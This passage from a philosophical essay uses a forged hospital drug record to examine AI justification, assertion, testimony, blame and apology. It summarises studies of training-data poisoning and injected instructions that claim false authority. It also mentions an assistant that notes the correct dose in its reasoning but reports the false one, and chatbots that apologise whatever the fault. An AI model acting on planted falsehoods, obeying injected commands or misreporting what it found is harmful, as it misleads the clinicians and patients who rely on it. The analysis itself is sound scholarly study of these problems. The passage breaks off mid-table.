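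The result for an even mixture is the most useful for the comparison with brainwashing. Someone who read the true and the false answer equally often, and had no other reason to prefer either, should become less certain. Instead, the models' answers moved from the truth to the falsehood, while the share of ambiguous answers stayed roughly between 25% and 35%. The change tended to come in sudden jumps. This looks more like the effect of repetition than a weighing of evidence. When all the texts are false, though, repetition and weighing evidence are harder to distinguish, because a reasonable student with only forged textbooks would also end up confident of the wrong answer.

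Churina and colleagues also asked the models to justify their false answers. After a little training, the models gave coherent explanations, such as that helium's atomic number is 4 because it has four protons. With more training, they still gave the false answers, but their explanations broke down into repetition or fragments.

The models' coherent explanations don't establish that they had reasons for their answers. An element's atomic number is its number of protons, so the explanation about helium only restates the false answer. Cardiff University's *True Believers?* discusses the idea that genuine believers can defend their beliefs with reasons, and objects that people can also learn a defence by repetition. A brainwashed person, for example, may be able to defend her beliefs at length.

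A model may repeat a planted falsehood when asked about it but make little use of it in other tasks. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on 1,000 false statements about each of several capitals, such as that the capital of France is Berlin. When asked directly, the models favoured the false capital 95.8–100% of the time. In a guessing game, a fixed rule chose one of eight cities based on a model's yes-or-no answers about groups of cities. The rule chose the false capital only 1.7–14.4 percentage points more often than with models trained on true statements.

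The gap is partly due to the game's design, which requires several answers favouring the false city before choosing it. But the gap also suggests that the models hadn't fully adopted the falsehood. A model might tell the nurse that the maximum is 400 mg but work out the number of tablets from 40 mg, and so fail Ma and Valton's test for belief. It would then be more like someone who has learned to recite a sentence than someone who has been brainwashed into believing it. Conversely, some models answered correctly when asked directly but still gave answers that led to the false city.

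Brainwashed people are also supposed to be hard to persuade. Yang and colleagues found that models often abandoned their own correct answers after seeing a false search result. If models give up planted falsehoods just as easily, a genuine record showing 40 mg might correct the assistant at once, whereas a brainwashed pharmacist would probably explain the record away.

Theories of justification disagree about how much it matters whether the corruption is in the training data or in the context. For a reliabilist, an answer drawn from a poisoned fact in training could be as well justified as one copied from a single forged record, because one poisoned fact among millions hardly affects the reliability of answering from training. If justification depends on the evidence in the context, the copied answer is better justified. Goldstein and Levinstein's suggestion about what a model's parameters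 contain implies that the planted figure can't be assessed until it becomes active in an answer.

### Where the three categories run together

Suppose the forged record contains the claim that patients who take less than 400 mg of the drug are in immediate danger. It contains no command, but an assistant that can place orders might order more of the drug. We can classify the case by asking whether the action would have been right if the planted text had been true. Here it would have been, so the assistant would be making a mistake of fact.

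This test is less convincing if the planted text states that the hospital has authorised records to give orders. If that were true, obeying would be right, so the test again classifies obedience as a mistake of fact. But a competent assistant shouldn't accept a claim to authority from a source that has none, just as the pharmacist shouldn't obey the slip because it adds "by order of the director". Obeying the planted text is therefore both a mistake of fact and a failure of competence.

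A text can also give a correct figure but describe it falsely. Tian and Rizoiu examined Facebook posts claiming that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Police reported taking legal action against 183 people but charging only 24 with deliberately lighting fires. After models were trained on the posts, 15 of 36 answers about the fires included claims of arson arrests, compared with 3 after training on corrected posts and 1 after training on neutral text. Most of these answers were to questions that didn't mention arson. In another experiment, training on the misleading wording led to claims of arson arrests even when the texts gave the figure as 24.

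In the dosage case, someone could correct 400 mg to 40 mg throughout the training data and still leave a false message in place. If the texts presented 40 mg as the starting dose when it was the daily maximum, an assistant might recommend increasing it.

Poisoned training can also make a model more likely to obey injected instructions. Churina and colleagues found that models trained only on the false versions became more vulnerable to them in a standard set of tests. If an assistant damaged in this way followed a command it would otherwise have ignored, its obedience would still be a fault in its competence, even though someone else had caused the fault.

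Some poisoned training data contains no wrong answers. In *Thought-Transfer*, Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues (2026) altered only the reasoning in training examples and left the answers correct, yet models trained on them gave biased responses on unrelated topics.

The same falsehood can also move from one category to another. Suppose the developers train the hospital's next assistant on the current one's answers, including the 400 mg it copied from the forged record. Restoring the record would correct the old assistant, but the new one might still answer 400 mg without consulting any record.

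## Is the output a warranted assertion, and may its reader believe it?

The nurse reads the sentence "The maximum dose is 400 mg", however the intruder's figure got into the answer. That output is warranted if it was epistemically proper to issue it. Philosophers have proposed norms for when it is epistemically proper to assert something, that is, to claim that it is the case. But they disagree about which norm is correct and about whether language models assert anything at all. There is also the question of whether the nurse may believe what she reads.

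### What may the pharmacist say?

It is easiest to start with the human pharmacist, who certainly makes an assertion when she tells the ward 400 mg. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* describes several possible norms, of which three matter most here:

- **The knowledge norm:** assert something only if you know it.
- **The truth norm:** assert something only if it is true.
- **The reasonable-belief norm:** assert something only if it is reasonable for you to believe it.

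The table applies them to the pharmacist who has read the falsified record and to one who guesses 40 mg without looking anything up.

| Norm | "400 mg", from the falsified record | "40 mg", from a guess |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Truth | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Reasonable belief | Allowed | Forbidden |

The truth norm gives odd results for both false and true assertions. In the encyclopedia's example, someone says that she has a cat at home, unaware that thieves have just stolen it. The truth norm forbids her to say this, but would allow her to say that she has no cat at home, even though she would then be lying. Defenders of the truth and knowledge norms usually grant that what she actually said seems proper, and say that she has an excuse for breaking the norm.

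The main evidence for the knowledge norm comes from how people talk. It would be absurd for the pharmacist to say "The maximum is 400 mg, but I don't know that it is". Ward staff can also ask her "How do you know?", which seems to presuppose that she ought to know. But "Are you sure?" is an equally natural challenge, so by the same reasoning she ought to be certain.

Lotteries provide a third piece of evidence. Suppose a lottery with 10,000 tickets has been drawn but nobody has seen the result. Many people think it would be wrong to tell a ticket-holder flatly that her ticket lost, even though the probability that it lost is 0.9999. If one record in 10,000 is false, the pharmacist's figure is just as likely to be right, yet she may surely pass it on. When the record is genuine, the knowledge norm explains the difference, because the pharmacist knows the dose and nobody yet knows that the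 ticket lost. When the record is false, she doesn't know the dose either, but her statement still seems more proper than the one about the ticket. Defenders of the norm can explain that only by appealing to excuses.

In *Norms of Assertion*, Lackey (2007) rejects the knowledge norm and defends a version of the reasonable-belief norm. One of her examples is Stella, a teacher who firmly believes in creationism but recognises that the scientific evidence favours evolution. Stella teaches her pupils that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*. She doesn't know this, because she doesn't believe it, but she seems right to say it. Lackey's norm requires only that the claim be reasonable for the speaker to believe, so it is easier to apply to the assistant than the knowledge norm. We would still have to explain what it means for a claim to be reasonable for an assistant to believe.

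Lackey also thinks that victims of the evil demon assert properly. If she is right, the intuition that supports internalism about justification supports a similar view of assertion, and the pharmacist was right to tell the ward 400 mg.

Psychologists and philosophers have tested such intuitions with a case much like the pharmacist's. In a 2013 study by John Turri, Maria's inventory lists a 1990 Rolex that she doesn't own, and a guest asks whether she has one. When Turri asked whether Maria should tell the guest that she does, most participants answered "No." Later researchers pointed out that Maria knew the inventory was occasionally wrong, so she had some reason for doubt. When they removed that detail and asked whether she was permitted to say she had the watch, most participants said she was.

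Neri Marsili and Alex Wiegmann found another problem with the word "should". It can refer to what would achieve a person's aims or to what a norm requires of her, and Turri's participants had mostly understood it in the first sense. In that first sense, the pharmacist should not have said 400 mg if she wanted the ward to have the right dose, but it doesn't follow that she broke a norm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the latest studies favour norms that don't require truth, though settling the matter will probably take more research.

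### Can a belief be justified but improper to assert?

Many philosophers hold that the deceived pharmacist's belief is justified but that she shouldn't have asserted it, because assertion requires truth or knowledge. Jonathan Sutton argues against this combination. He holds that if someone's belief is justified and she asserts it, her assertion is warranted. Together with the knowledge norm, this principle yields a short argument:

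1. If the pharmacist's belief is justified and she asserts it, her assertion is warranted.
2. Her assertion is warranted only if she knows that the maximum is 400 mg.
3. She asserts it but doesn't know it.
4. So her belief isn't justified.

Sutton accepts the conclusion because he thinks only knowledge is justified. Someone who shares Lackey's intuition can keep the first line and reject the second. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the issue, it is hard to see how saying something could be wrong if there is nothing wrong with believing it.

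The best reason to reject the first line is that other people rely on what we say. Suppose you defrost a curry that you vaguely remember making for a vegan dinner. You might tell a friend who mildly dislikes cheese that there is none in it, but you would need better evidence if she had a dangerous allergy to it. Mikkel Gerken and Rachel McKinnon have proposed norms that require more justification in some contexts than in others. Under such a norm, the pharmacist may be justified in believing the 400 mg figure but need a second source before she tells the ward.

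Sutton could reply that the second source is a moral or professional requirement, and that her assertion was still *epistemically* proper without it. Our intuitions can't easily settle this, because they are usually about whether it was right, all things considered, to say something.

Even if Sutton's principle is true, it implies only that a justified belief is proper to assert, not that every proper assertion expresses a justified belief. Stella's assertion is proper but doesn't express one. So the assistant's answer could be warranted even if the assistant has no beliefs, provided it can make assertions.

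### Do language models assert?

In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) hold that something can make assertions only if its outputs have the function of describing and the agents it deals with can sanction it. A model trained only to continue text fails the first requirement. A model further trained to give correct answers, or to stick to its sources, may meet the first requirement but fails the second.

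The second requirement fits C. S. Peirce's account of assertion, in which someone who asserts a falsehood becomes liable to a social or moral penalty "unless he has a definite and sufficient excuse". The pharmacist risks her colleagues' reproach, and can point to the break-in as her excuse. Nurses might stop using an assistant that had misled them, but they would also stop using a faulty thermometer, so a loss of trust isn't enough to count as such a penalty. If Butlin and Viebahn are right, the norms of assertion don't apply to the assistant, and its answer is neither a warranted nor an unwarranted assertion.

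They also consider proxy assertion, in which an AI system's output counts as an assertion by a person. A press officer who reads out a statement asserts it on behalf of a company, and the assistant might similarly speak for the hospital. Whether the answer is warranted would then depend on what the hospital knows or may reasonably believe, not on what is in the assistant's context. Suppose the chief pharmacist remembers that the maximum is 40 mg. The hospital would be asserting 400 mg although its expert knew better, and we would have to decide whether her knowledge counts as the hospital's, which is a separate question from who should answer for the mistake.

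One difficulty with this solution in the dosage case is that nobody at the hospital wrote, approved or even saw the sentence before the nurse did. Williams and Bayne (2024) reject the solution in *Chatting with Bots*. They weigh the case for and against saying that chatbots assert, look at how assertion develops in children, and conclude that we need an intermediate category, *proto-assertion*, which includes what chatbots produce. Adults correct a small child's statements long before she understands that she ought to have evidence for them. By analogy, we could say that the 400 mg answer was what a competent speaker with that record should have said, without claiming that the assistant was under any obligation. The answer would be warranted only in this weaker sense.

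Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, denies that current models assert. The argument depends on *discursive respect*, a disposition to take proper account of what the other person wants from a conversation and to speak accordingly. In outline, it runs:

1. Cooperative speech requires discursive respect, which current models lack.
2. To assert, a speaker must be able to pass on knowledge in the way that the most successful human assertions do.
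3. That requires the ability to speak cooperatively.
4. So current models can't assert.

Almotahari argues that models lack discursive respect because respect within a shared project has to be mutual. If you take trouble over my questions and I show you no respect in return, I am taking advantage of you. We don't owe models this kind of respect, so they can't have it for us. This is the weakest part of the argument, because someone who thinks models have discursive respect would probably also think we owe them some in return.

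Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller raise a different objection. They ask why an airport loudspeaker announcement should be an assertion when an employee makes it but not when a computer does. The message has the same function either way, and passengers learn the same thing from it. Almotahari replies that if the computer's message doesn't depend on cooperation, it passes on knowledge in a different way, perhaps as a reliable clock does. This difference affects whether the output can be warranted, though passengers may not care about it, because a clock that shows the wrong time hasn't asserted anything improperly. On this view, we can ask only whether the assistant's answer was accurate and whether its answers are reliable.

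Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, goes further and argues that the outputs of current chatbots have no literal meaning on widely accepted theories. Chatbots don't intend to communicate, don't follow linguistic conventions, and may not have the right causal connections to the things their words seem to be about. People still learn from them through a kind of make-believe. For example, we can tell someone where the town of Crotone is by pretending that Italy is a boot and saying that the town is on its arch. Likewise, the nurse treats the text on her screen as if somebody had told her the dose, and can learn the real dose this way when the record is correct.

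On Mallory's account, the assertion is warranted only within the pretence, where a careful speaker looked up the record and reported it, as the pharmacist did. Outside the pretence, the output is only a text, not an assertion, and it turns out to be a poor guide to the dose.

When the nurse looks up a dose, she may not be pretending that anyone is there, any more than she does when she reads a label. Pretence is plausible in a conversation about one's feelings, such as the one Mallory discusses with ELIZA, a simple 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist. A secretary who had watched Joseph Weizenbaum write it asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. Weizenbaum thought people like her were deluded, but Mallory suggests that she was absorbed in a game and still knew it was a program.

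### "The record gives 400 mg"

The assistant could avoid asserting a falsehood by attributing the figure to its source. "The drug's record gives 400 mg" is true, and a pharmacist who has read the record knows it, so she may say it under any of the three norms. Attribution therefore seems to avoid the dispute about false assertions.

However, an attributed claim can be false too. The assistant's request might have gone to an impostor tool that never read the record.

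| Answer | The tool reads an altered record | An impostor tool invents the figure |
|---|---|---|
| "The maximum dose is 400 mg" | False | False |
| "The drug's record gives 400 mg" | True | False |
| "The tool returned 400 mg" | True | True |

Each step down the table makes the answer safer but less useful to the nurse, who asked about the drug. If the pharmacist replied only that the record gives 400 mg, the nurse would assume that the pharmacist trusted the record, since otherwise the reply wouldn't answer her question. The philosopher Paul Grice called such an indirect message an *implicature*. A norm of assertion applies only to what a speaker asserts, so she can obey even the knowledge norm and still leave her hearer with a false belief. If the assistant doesn't intend to communicate, it may be unable to implicate anything in Grice's sense, but the nurse will still draw the same conclusion.

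The nurse does learn from the attribution which source to check, and that the answer can be no better than that source. Attribution also affects who has to defend the claim. John MacFarlane holds that someone who makes an assertion must give grounds for it when appropriately challenged, or pass that duty to another speaker on whose word she relied. An AI that says "according to the record" passes the duty on in advance. In the dosage case, though, the intruder entered the figure and can't offer any grounds for it.

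Attributing every figure to the record doesn't help the nurse tell which figures are false. The assistants at North and South would both say "The record gives 400 mg", but the maximum is 400 mg only at North.

Another program may lose the attribution. Suppose the hospital's prescribing software asks the assistant for the maximum dose and stores the number so that it can block larger orders. It stores only 400, so when a doctor orders 300 mg, it lets the order through, however carefully the assistant worded its answer. Storing the name of the source wouldn't help either, unless the software had a rule that used it, such as holding any order above the usual dose until a pharmacist had found a second source for the maximum.

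### May the nurse believe the answer?

The nurse hasn't seen the record. She has only the assistant's answer and whatever she knows about the assistant, so her evidence is less direct than the pharmacist's.

People often form beliefs in this way. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus (2025) describes an online shop whose website lists a product as out of stock. Magnus believes this and acts on it, while accepting that the site could be wrong. Relying on the website to this extent doesn't require deciding whether it can assert things. If the shop turned out to have one left, we would hardly call the belief unreasonable. If the nurse's assistant is enough like the website, the nurse can be justified in believing a false report from it.

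Magnus argues that five methods people use to decide whether to believe a source work poorly on chatbots. A chatbot can't be an authority, since it models only what people write and has no independent contact with the world. Its style is a poor guide, because it can write like an expert on subjects where it is wrong. Readers can reject absurd claims, but plausibility is little reason to believe one, because chatbots don't distinguish reporting from guessing. Checking a chatbot on familiar topics doesn't show how it will do on others. Asking several chatbots is little better than asking one, and a reader who also consults traditional sources may not need the chatbot.

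These points are strongest for a chatbot that answers from its training. Magnus's main example uses ChatGPT 3.5, which often answered well about a general topic in the philosophy of science and then badly about a little-known thesis related to it. An assistant that really does copy its figures from a drug database is closer to the shop's website. The nurse could test it on twenty drugs whose doses she knows. If it gets them all right, she has some reason to trust it on a twenty-first, because it would be a strange coincidence if it became unreliable exactly where her knowledge ended.

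An intruder can arrange that coincidence by altering only the records of rarely used drugs. The test would then mislead her, but she would still be justified in relying on it unless she had reason to suspect the tampering. But she may have reasons for doubt that the assistant lacks. If she has given this drug for years and never seen a dose above 30 mg, a dose of 400 mg should surprise her, and she ought to check before believing it.

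Magnus advises against trusting a chatbot without a reason you can explain clearly. The nurse might have one. Suppose the hospital compared 2,000 of the assistant's answers about doses with a printed guide and found that 1,996, or 99.8%, were correct. If she knows this and has no reason to doubt today's answer, she can explain why she believes it. A second nurse who believes the same false figure because the assistant sounds confident has no such explanation.

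This defence doesn't require the assistant's answer to be an assertion. Some philosophers think that hearers are entitled to believe what speakers tell them, even without evidence that the speakers are reliable. Sanford Goldberg explains this entitlement by a norm of assertion that speaker and hearer both know about, and by the speaker's acceptance of responsibility for answering challenges. If the assistant can't make assertions, the nurse doesn't have this entitlement, unless the hospital is speaking through the assistant. *Reductionists* about testimony hold that our reasons for believing speakers always come from other sources, such as experience of their accuracy. On their view, the nurse can treat the assistant much as she would treat a person with the same record.

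Petruzella (2025), in *The Inconsistency Critique*, uses Edward Craig's distinction between an *informant*, whom we question and hold to standards of honesty, and a *mere source*, such as a thermometer. Petruzella observes that people usually treat chatbots as informants: they argue with the chatbots, accept their corrections and get annoyed at evasive answers. That may be accurate, but it doesn't show that the assistant deserves the trust that a sincere person would. It is safer for the nurse to treat the assistant as a mere source and ask how accurate it has been. Someone who reads a faulty thermometer can be justified in her false belief about the temperature, although the thermometer has no justification to pass on to her.

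*AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony* (Freiman 2024) introduced the term "AI-testimony" for outputs that resemble testimony. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (Bell 2026) argues that new terms do little to help us decide when to rely on a system. It proposes that we instead model the system as if it were a human testifier, while accounting for how the two differ.

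For the nurse, the assistant is like a clerk who reads her figures from the database over the telephone. If the clerk has been accurate for years, she may believe him when he says 400 mg, even though the record is false. The comparison holds for accuracy in copying, which her belief mainly depends on. It fails if she also assumes that a clerk would have remembered reading out 40 mg last week and mentioned the change. The assistant has no memory of last week, so its silence gives her no reason to think the figure hasn't changed.

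## Can a system be blameless if it cannot be blamed?

The nurse may have had good reason to believe the assistant, but the dose was still wrong. When the error comes out, people at the hospital may say that you can't blame the assistant. They are defending it if they mean that it did as well as anyone could have with a forged record. But if they mean that software can't be blamed for anything, they aren't defending it, because they could say the same of an assistant that had made up the dose.

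### Excuse and exemption

The distinction behind these two remarks owes much to Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), which connects blame with reactive attitudes, our responses to the goodwill or ill will that people show in their actions. If you tread on my hand out of contempt, I resent it, a bystander may feel indignant, and you ought to feel guilty.

As the philosopher Paul Russell explains, an excuse in Strawson's sense shows that the quality of your will was unobjectionable, however bad the injury, perhaps because somebody pushed you. An exemption shows that you are not a suitable target for attitudes such as resentment, as with an infant. We then adopt what Strawson called the objective attitude and treat the person as someone to manage rather than reason with. In its guide to Strawson's essay, the Open University adds that some people are less than fully responsible only temporarily,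 while others are so because of who or how they are, such as children and addicts. The pharmacist delirious with fever is a temporary case.

A thermostat is always exempt from blame. Suppose it shows 35 degrees in a cold room because somebody is holding a lighter under it. The lighter does not excuse the thermostat, because nobody would have resented the reading even if the sensor had been broken. A person's excuse depends on what happened, so the pharmacist loses hers if she saw a warning and ignored it. Because the thermostat is blameless whatever happened, its blamelessness does not count in its favour.

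If the assistant is exempt in the same way, it is blameless in the basic dosage case, and equally blameless when it obeys an injected command or when it writes the correct figure in its reasoning and then reports the false one. An engineer would want to fix those last two faults and wouldn't find a comparable fault in the basic case, but calling the assistant blameless doesn't capture that difference.

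### Would the assistant meet the conditions for an excuse?

On Williamson's account, a person has an excuse if she does what someone disposed to comply with the norm would have done. The account doesn't mention experience, and things without experiences can have dispositions. A glass, for example, is disposed to break. We can therefore try applying the account to the assistant if we replace his norm of belief with one for outputs, such as "report a figure only if it is correct".

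Suppose the assistant generally answers from records that look sound and checks those that don't. It then has a disposition to comply, which it exercised when it reported 400 mg. Suppose instead that it passes on whatever any tool returns. It still gave the answer that a well-disposed assistant would have given, but its excuse is weaker because it resembles the usually careless pharmacist who does the right thing for once. The hospital can't tell from this answer which kind of assistant it has, and would have to test it on other records. Yang and colleagues found that their models often gave up correct answers for false ones in search results, which is a reason not to assume the assistant is the better kind.

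There is some precedent for extending the account beyond mature human reasoners. Boult (2019), in *Excuses, exemptions, and derivative norms*, considers "prospective agents", who can also break norms blamelessly. These are presumably those still acquiring the capacities of full agents. Boult proposes to explain their standing by norms that govern agents' dispositions, whereas other theories of excuse appeal to rational excellence.

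But the thermostat also meets Williamson's condition. It is disposed to show the right temperature, and with the lighter under it, it does what any good thermostat would do. If meeting the condition were enough for an excuse, the thermostat would be excused, although nobody could have blamed it. The condition is better understood as a way to decide which blameable agents are excused. For an assistant that nobody could blame, meeting the condition shows only that a person who did the same would have had an excuse.

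That is still a favourable verdict on how the assistant worked. It may even be more than an excuse, because Dykstra, in *What is the tertiary norm of belief?*, also rejects Williamson's argument that meeting his condition doesn't justify a belief.

Strawson's own account is harder to apply. The pharmacist's mistake shows no disregard for the patient, so the quality of her will excuses her. The assistant's mistake shows no disregard either, but neither does a thermostat's. A lack of disregard counts in something's favour only if it was capable of disregard. One could say an assistant has something like a bad will if it ranks a quick answer above a safe one. The assistant in the basic case showed no such ranking, so it would be excused. Someone who thinks ill will must be an attitude towards a person may reply that a ranking of goals is only a setting.

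On other accounts, an excuse depends on how things looked from the agent's point of view. If the text in its context is enough to give the assistant a point of view, the assistant has much the same excuse as the pharmacist. If a point of view requires conscious seemings, and the assistant has none, it can't have this kind of excuse.

### Moral agency without experience

Many philosophers would exempt the assistant simply because they think it isn't conscious. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, argues that this is too quick. Semler defines a moral agent roughly as something that can act for moral reasons and be morally responsible for what it does. Such an agent needs to be able to use its information in reasoning and memory, but Semler denies that being one has to feel like anything. The argument goes through four capacities that moral agency seems to require:

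- **Action.** On the standard theory, acting for a reason takes beliefs, desires and intentions. Someone who packs her passport for Zurich believes that Switzerland is a country, but having that belief doesn't feel like anything.
- **Moral concepts.** We think about other people's pain without feeling it. A system could likewise know that people in pain want it to stop, and that it is bad to cause pain.
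- **Responsiveness to moral reasons.** The agent has to notice what matters morally, treat it as a reason, and decide differently when the reasons are different.
- **Moral understanding.** The agent has to follow and give explanations of why something is wrong, and apply them to similar cases.

The most serious objection concerns moral understanding. Carissa Véliz holds that an agent must have some sense of what pleasure and pain are, even if it hasn't felt every kind of pain. Without this experience, it couldn't grasp why hurting people matters. Semler replies that someone who has never been a refugee can understand why it matters morally that another person is one. We also know that it is wrong to harm an octopus, although we can't imagine how its suffering feels.

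But everyone in these examples has felt some pain, so they show only that a moral agent doesn't need an experience that matches the victim's, not that it could manage without ever having felt pain. Semler admits this and calls the claim partly speculative, but asks Véliz's side to explain why *knowing* that pain is bad isn't enough. That request is reasonable, but it only shifts the burden of proof. Semler also accepts that the argument won't persuade people whose theories of responsibility centre on emotions, as Strawson's does.

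If Semler is right, the assistant's lack of conscious experience doesn't exempt it, but its lack of some other capacity might. Semler excludes simple chatbots, and doesn't think that simple, correct use of moral words is enough for having moral concepts. More capable systems need testing. An engineer could keep the drug record the same and vary what the nurse says about the patient. If the assistant checks a second source more often when an overdose would be more dangerous, the danger seems to function as a reason for it. If it never does, however the engineer describes the danger, it probably lacks the responsiveness Semler requires. It would then be exempt whether or not it was conscious.

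### Is there any point in blaming an assistant?

Even if the assistant is exempt, blaming it might do some good. Altehenger and Menges (2024), in *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, ask what blame does for us and whether blaming AI systems would do the same. They consider only systems that represent the world, have goals and act on both, a standard they assume many current systems meet. They conclude that we have a *pro tanto* reason to blame such systems, meaning a reason that other reasons may outweigh.

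They don't rely on retribution, because they deny that harming a guilty party is good in itself and doubt that blame could harm current systems. But they argue that blame could improve a system's behaviour if developers used people's complaints to retrain it. A machine might even respond better to criticism than a person would, since it needn't become defensive or accuse somebody else.

Other uses of blame don't require the target to understand it. People still condemn slaveholders who died long ago, partly to work out together what was wrong and to record their protest. Altehenger and Menges imagine a self-driving car that puts a quick journey above the safety of pedestrians. Someone who blames the car protests against those priorities and signals to others that she cares about pedestrians. In another of their examples, an AI system that draws up staff plans starts neglecting them to search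 for bargains. When its users stop relying on it, they adjust their relationship with it, as they might with a careless employee.

The table applies these functions to the basic dosage case.

| Function of blame | Can blaming AI systems serve it, according to Altehenger and Menges? | Would blaming the assistant for the 400 mg answer serve it? |
|---|---|---|
| Retribution | Probably not | Probably not |
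| Changing behaviour | Yes, if the system can learn from blame | It might make the assistant doubt genuine records as well |
| Conversation about what was wrong | Yes, at least among people | Yes, but the conversation should soon turn to the break-in |
| Protest | Yes | No, because the assistant showed no bad priorities |
| Signalling one's values | Yes | Condemning the intruder would do it better |
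| Managing relationships | Yes | Only if the assistant itself has become less reliable |

The most practical aim of blame is to change the assistant's behaviour, but here it could do harm. The assistants at North and South received identical text, so feedback that penalised South's false answer would also discourage North's true one. With enough such feedback, the model could end up objecting to correct and incorrect records equally often. Blame would be more useful if the assistant had noted the correct figure in its reasoning but not mentioned it, because developers could train it to report the conflict.

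Altehenger and Menges distinguish whether blame *makes sense* from whether it is *deserved*. Blame is fully appropriate only if it is deserved, and they leave open whether an AI system can deserve it. But the usual reason not to blame people who don't deserve it is that blame would hurt them unfairly. If blame can't hurt the assistant, that reason doesn't apply, and it could make sense to blame the assistant even if it is exempt.

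One worry is that blaming a system would let the people at fault escape attention. Altehenger and Menges agree that this risk can outweigh the reason to blame the system. But they add that sometimes no person is at fault, and that sometimes a victim needs an immediate show of support while the culprit is out of reach. A nurse who shouts at the screen in front of the patient's family might be showing such support. Once the hospital discovers that an intruder altered the record, though, blaming the assistant would mostly distract from the intruder.

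### Lowering trust: blame or recalibration?

The blame discussed so far has been moral, or close to it. Some philosophers think there is also *epistemic blame*, a distinct response to failures in how people form beliefs or inquire. In an example from the survey article *Epistemic Blame*, Susan blames her colleague Max for relying on tabloids to learn about Prince Harry's love life. Max has been careless about his sources, but he has done nothing immoral.

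Philosophers disagree about what Susan's blame consists of. It could be an emotion such as resentment, though few people resent someone for choosing a bad newspaper. Jessica Brown takes it to be a set of dispositions, such as being inclined to reproach Max or ask for his reasons, that come from wishing he hadn't believed badly. Adam Piovarchy suggests that the purpose of epistemic blame is to train people to respond to epistemic reasons.

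Boult's account is the easiest to apply to the assistant. It holds that members of a community expect one another to meet certain standards in what they believe, and intend to take one another's word unless they have good reason not to. We blame someone epistemically when we judge that she has fallen short of these standards and adjust our relationship with her accordingly, typically by trusting her less. If a friend turns out to be dogmatic about climate change, you might stop taking her word on that subject. The nurse will presumably trust the assistant less after the break-in, so on Boult's account she may seem to be blaming it.

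Sceptics reply that ordinary evaluation already does this. If I tell you that somebody's belief is irrational, I am warning you not to rely on her and putting some pressure on her to do better. It isn't clear what blame would add. The survey suggests that blame goes beyond a negative judgement because it engages the person who blames. It quotes Pamela Hieronymi's remark that blame has a characteristic "sting". Lowering one's trust in a source often has no such sting.

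We also lower our trust in people whom we excuse or exempt. Piovarchy, in *Epistemic Blame isn't Relationship Modification*, discusses Tim Smartt's examples of a child, someone raised in a cult and someone under the influence of drugs. We shouldn't rely on what they tell us, but it would be wrong to blame them. Boult replies that lowering trust is blame only when we also judge the person culpable. Piovarchy objects that we then need a separate theory of who is culpable, and once we have one, the talk of relationships adds very little.

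Boult's account draws on T. M. Scanlon's theory of moral blame, which can separate the excused from the culpable. If a friend promises to help you move house and then falls into a coma, you stop expecting help but don't blame her, because her absence shows nothing about her attitude to you. Piovarchy doubts that this works for beliefs. A careless believer usually thinks she is following the evidence, and her false belief shows what she thinks about its subject rather than how she regards other people.

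Suppose the nurse used to expect one wrong dose in 10,000, and an audit after the break-in finds that the intruder altered 50 of the database's 10,000 records. Until somebody restores them, she should expect about one wrong dose in 200. Her trust in a human pharmacist who reads from the same database should fall by the same amount. Once the staff restore the records and lock the intruder out, she can trust both the system and the pharmacist as much as before. This is recalibration, because her trust changes only with the expected rate of error.

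If the assistant had ignored a warning beside the record, her trust in it should stay lower even after the staff restored the database, because it might ignore the next warning too. She would also trust a thermometer less if it sometimes stuck, so her lower trust need not be blame, though it may look more like it. To blame the assistant on Boult's amended account, she would also have to judge it culpable, and she can't correctly do that if it is exempt. The same doubt applies to the AI system that neglected its staff plans, since its users may have stopped relying on it only because they expected more bad plans.

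### What an assistant's apology is worth

People who can be blamed can usually respond by denying what happened, offering an excuse or apologising. Chatbots produce apologies too, and if these were genuine, they would be some evidence that a chatbot can take responsibility. In *Chatbot apologies* (2025), Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz argue that they are not genuine. In one example, a user began by complaining to Microsoft's Copilot that a wrong answer a few days earlier had cost $130. Copilot replied that it was really sorry, that it understood how frustrating this was and that it wanted to put things right, although the user hadn't yet said what the question was.

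Magnus and colleagues compare chatbot apologies with the philosopher Nick Smith's ideal of a *categorical apology*, in which the person apologising, among other things, accepts responsibility, identifies the moral principle she broke, feels appropriate sorrow and commits to doing better. They conclude that a chatbot's apology is at best rote, like a bank's recorded message about the delay in answering your call. They think chatbots lack the first-person attitudes that apologies express and the ability to make and keep a commitment to another person.

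One of their points doesn't depend on what chatbots feel or believe. Chatbots tend to apologise whenever a user complains, whether or not the complaint is justified. If a chatbot apologises as often when its answer was right as when it was wrong, its apology is no evidence of an error, just as doubt from someone who doubts everything is no evidence of a forgery.

In the dosage case, an apology for carelessness would also be inaccurate. If the nurse complained, the pharmacist could say she was sorry about the patient, but she would also explain that somebody had forged the record. That explanation is an excuse, and she could offer it only after finding out about the break-in. An assistant that immediately apologises for its "mistake" accepts blame for a fault it may not have committed. If it also promises to be more careful, it probably can't keep the promise, because its parameters are fixed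 and it won't remember the conversation. Its developers would have to make the change.

Some of these failings are stronger grounds for exemption than others. An assistant's lack of sorrow matters only if moral agency requires feeling, which Semler denies. But an assistant that apologises whether or not it was at fault isn't responding to reasons, and that counts against its being a moral agent even on Semler's view.

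Developers may be able to correct this. Magnus and colleagues suggest that a better chatbot might apologise more fully for more serious errors, refuse to apologise when it had done nothing wrong, and give a credible sign that it would not repeat the error. They would still deny that it felt remorse or took responsibility. But the nurse could learn something from its reply, especially if the assistant rechecked the figure against a second source before it commented on fault.

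## Who answers for the error?

Excusing or exempting the assistant doesn't excuse anyone else. If the nurse gives a patient 400 mg, the patient can still ask which people should answer for it. Answering can mean explaining what happened, accepting blame or paying compensation, and these may fall to different people. For example, a company may owe compensation for a fault it took every care to avoid, while an intruder who deserves most of the blame may never pay anything.

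### Five parties

To separate the roles, suppose an outside company maintains the drug database, a developer sells the assistant to the hospital, the hospital puts it on the wards, and the nurse gives the dose herself.

| Party | What they could foresee | What check they could have supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder | That somebody might act on a false dose | None needed; he could have left the record alone |
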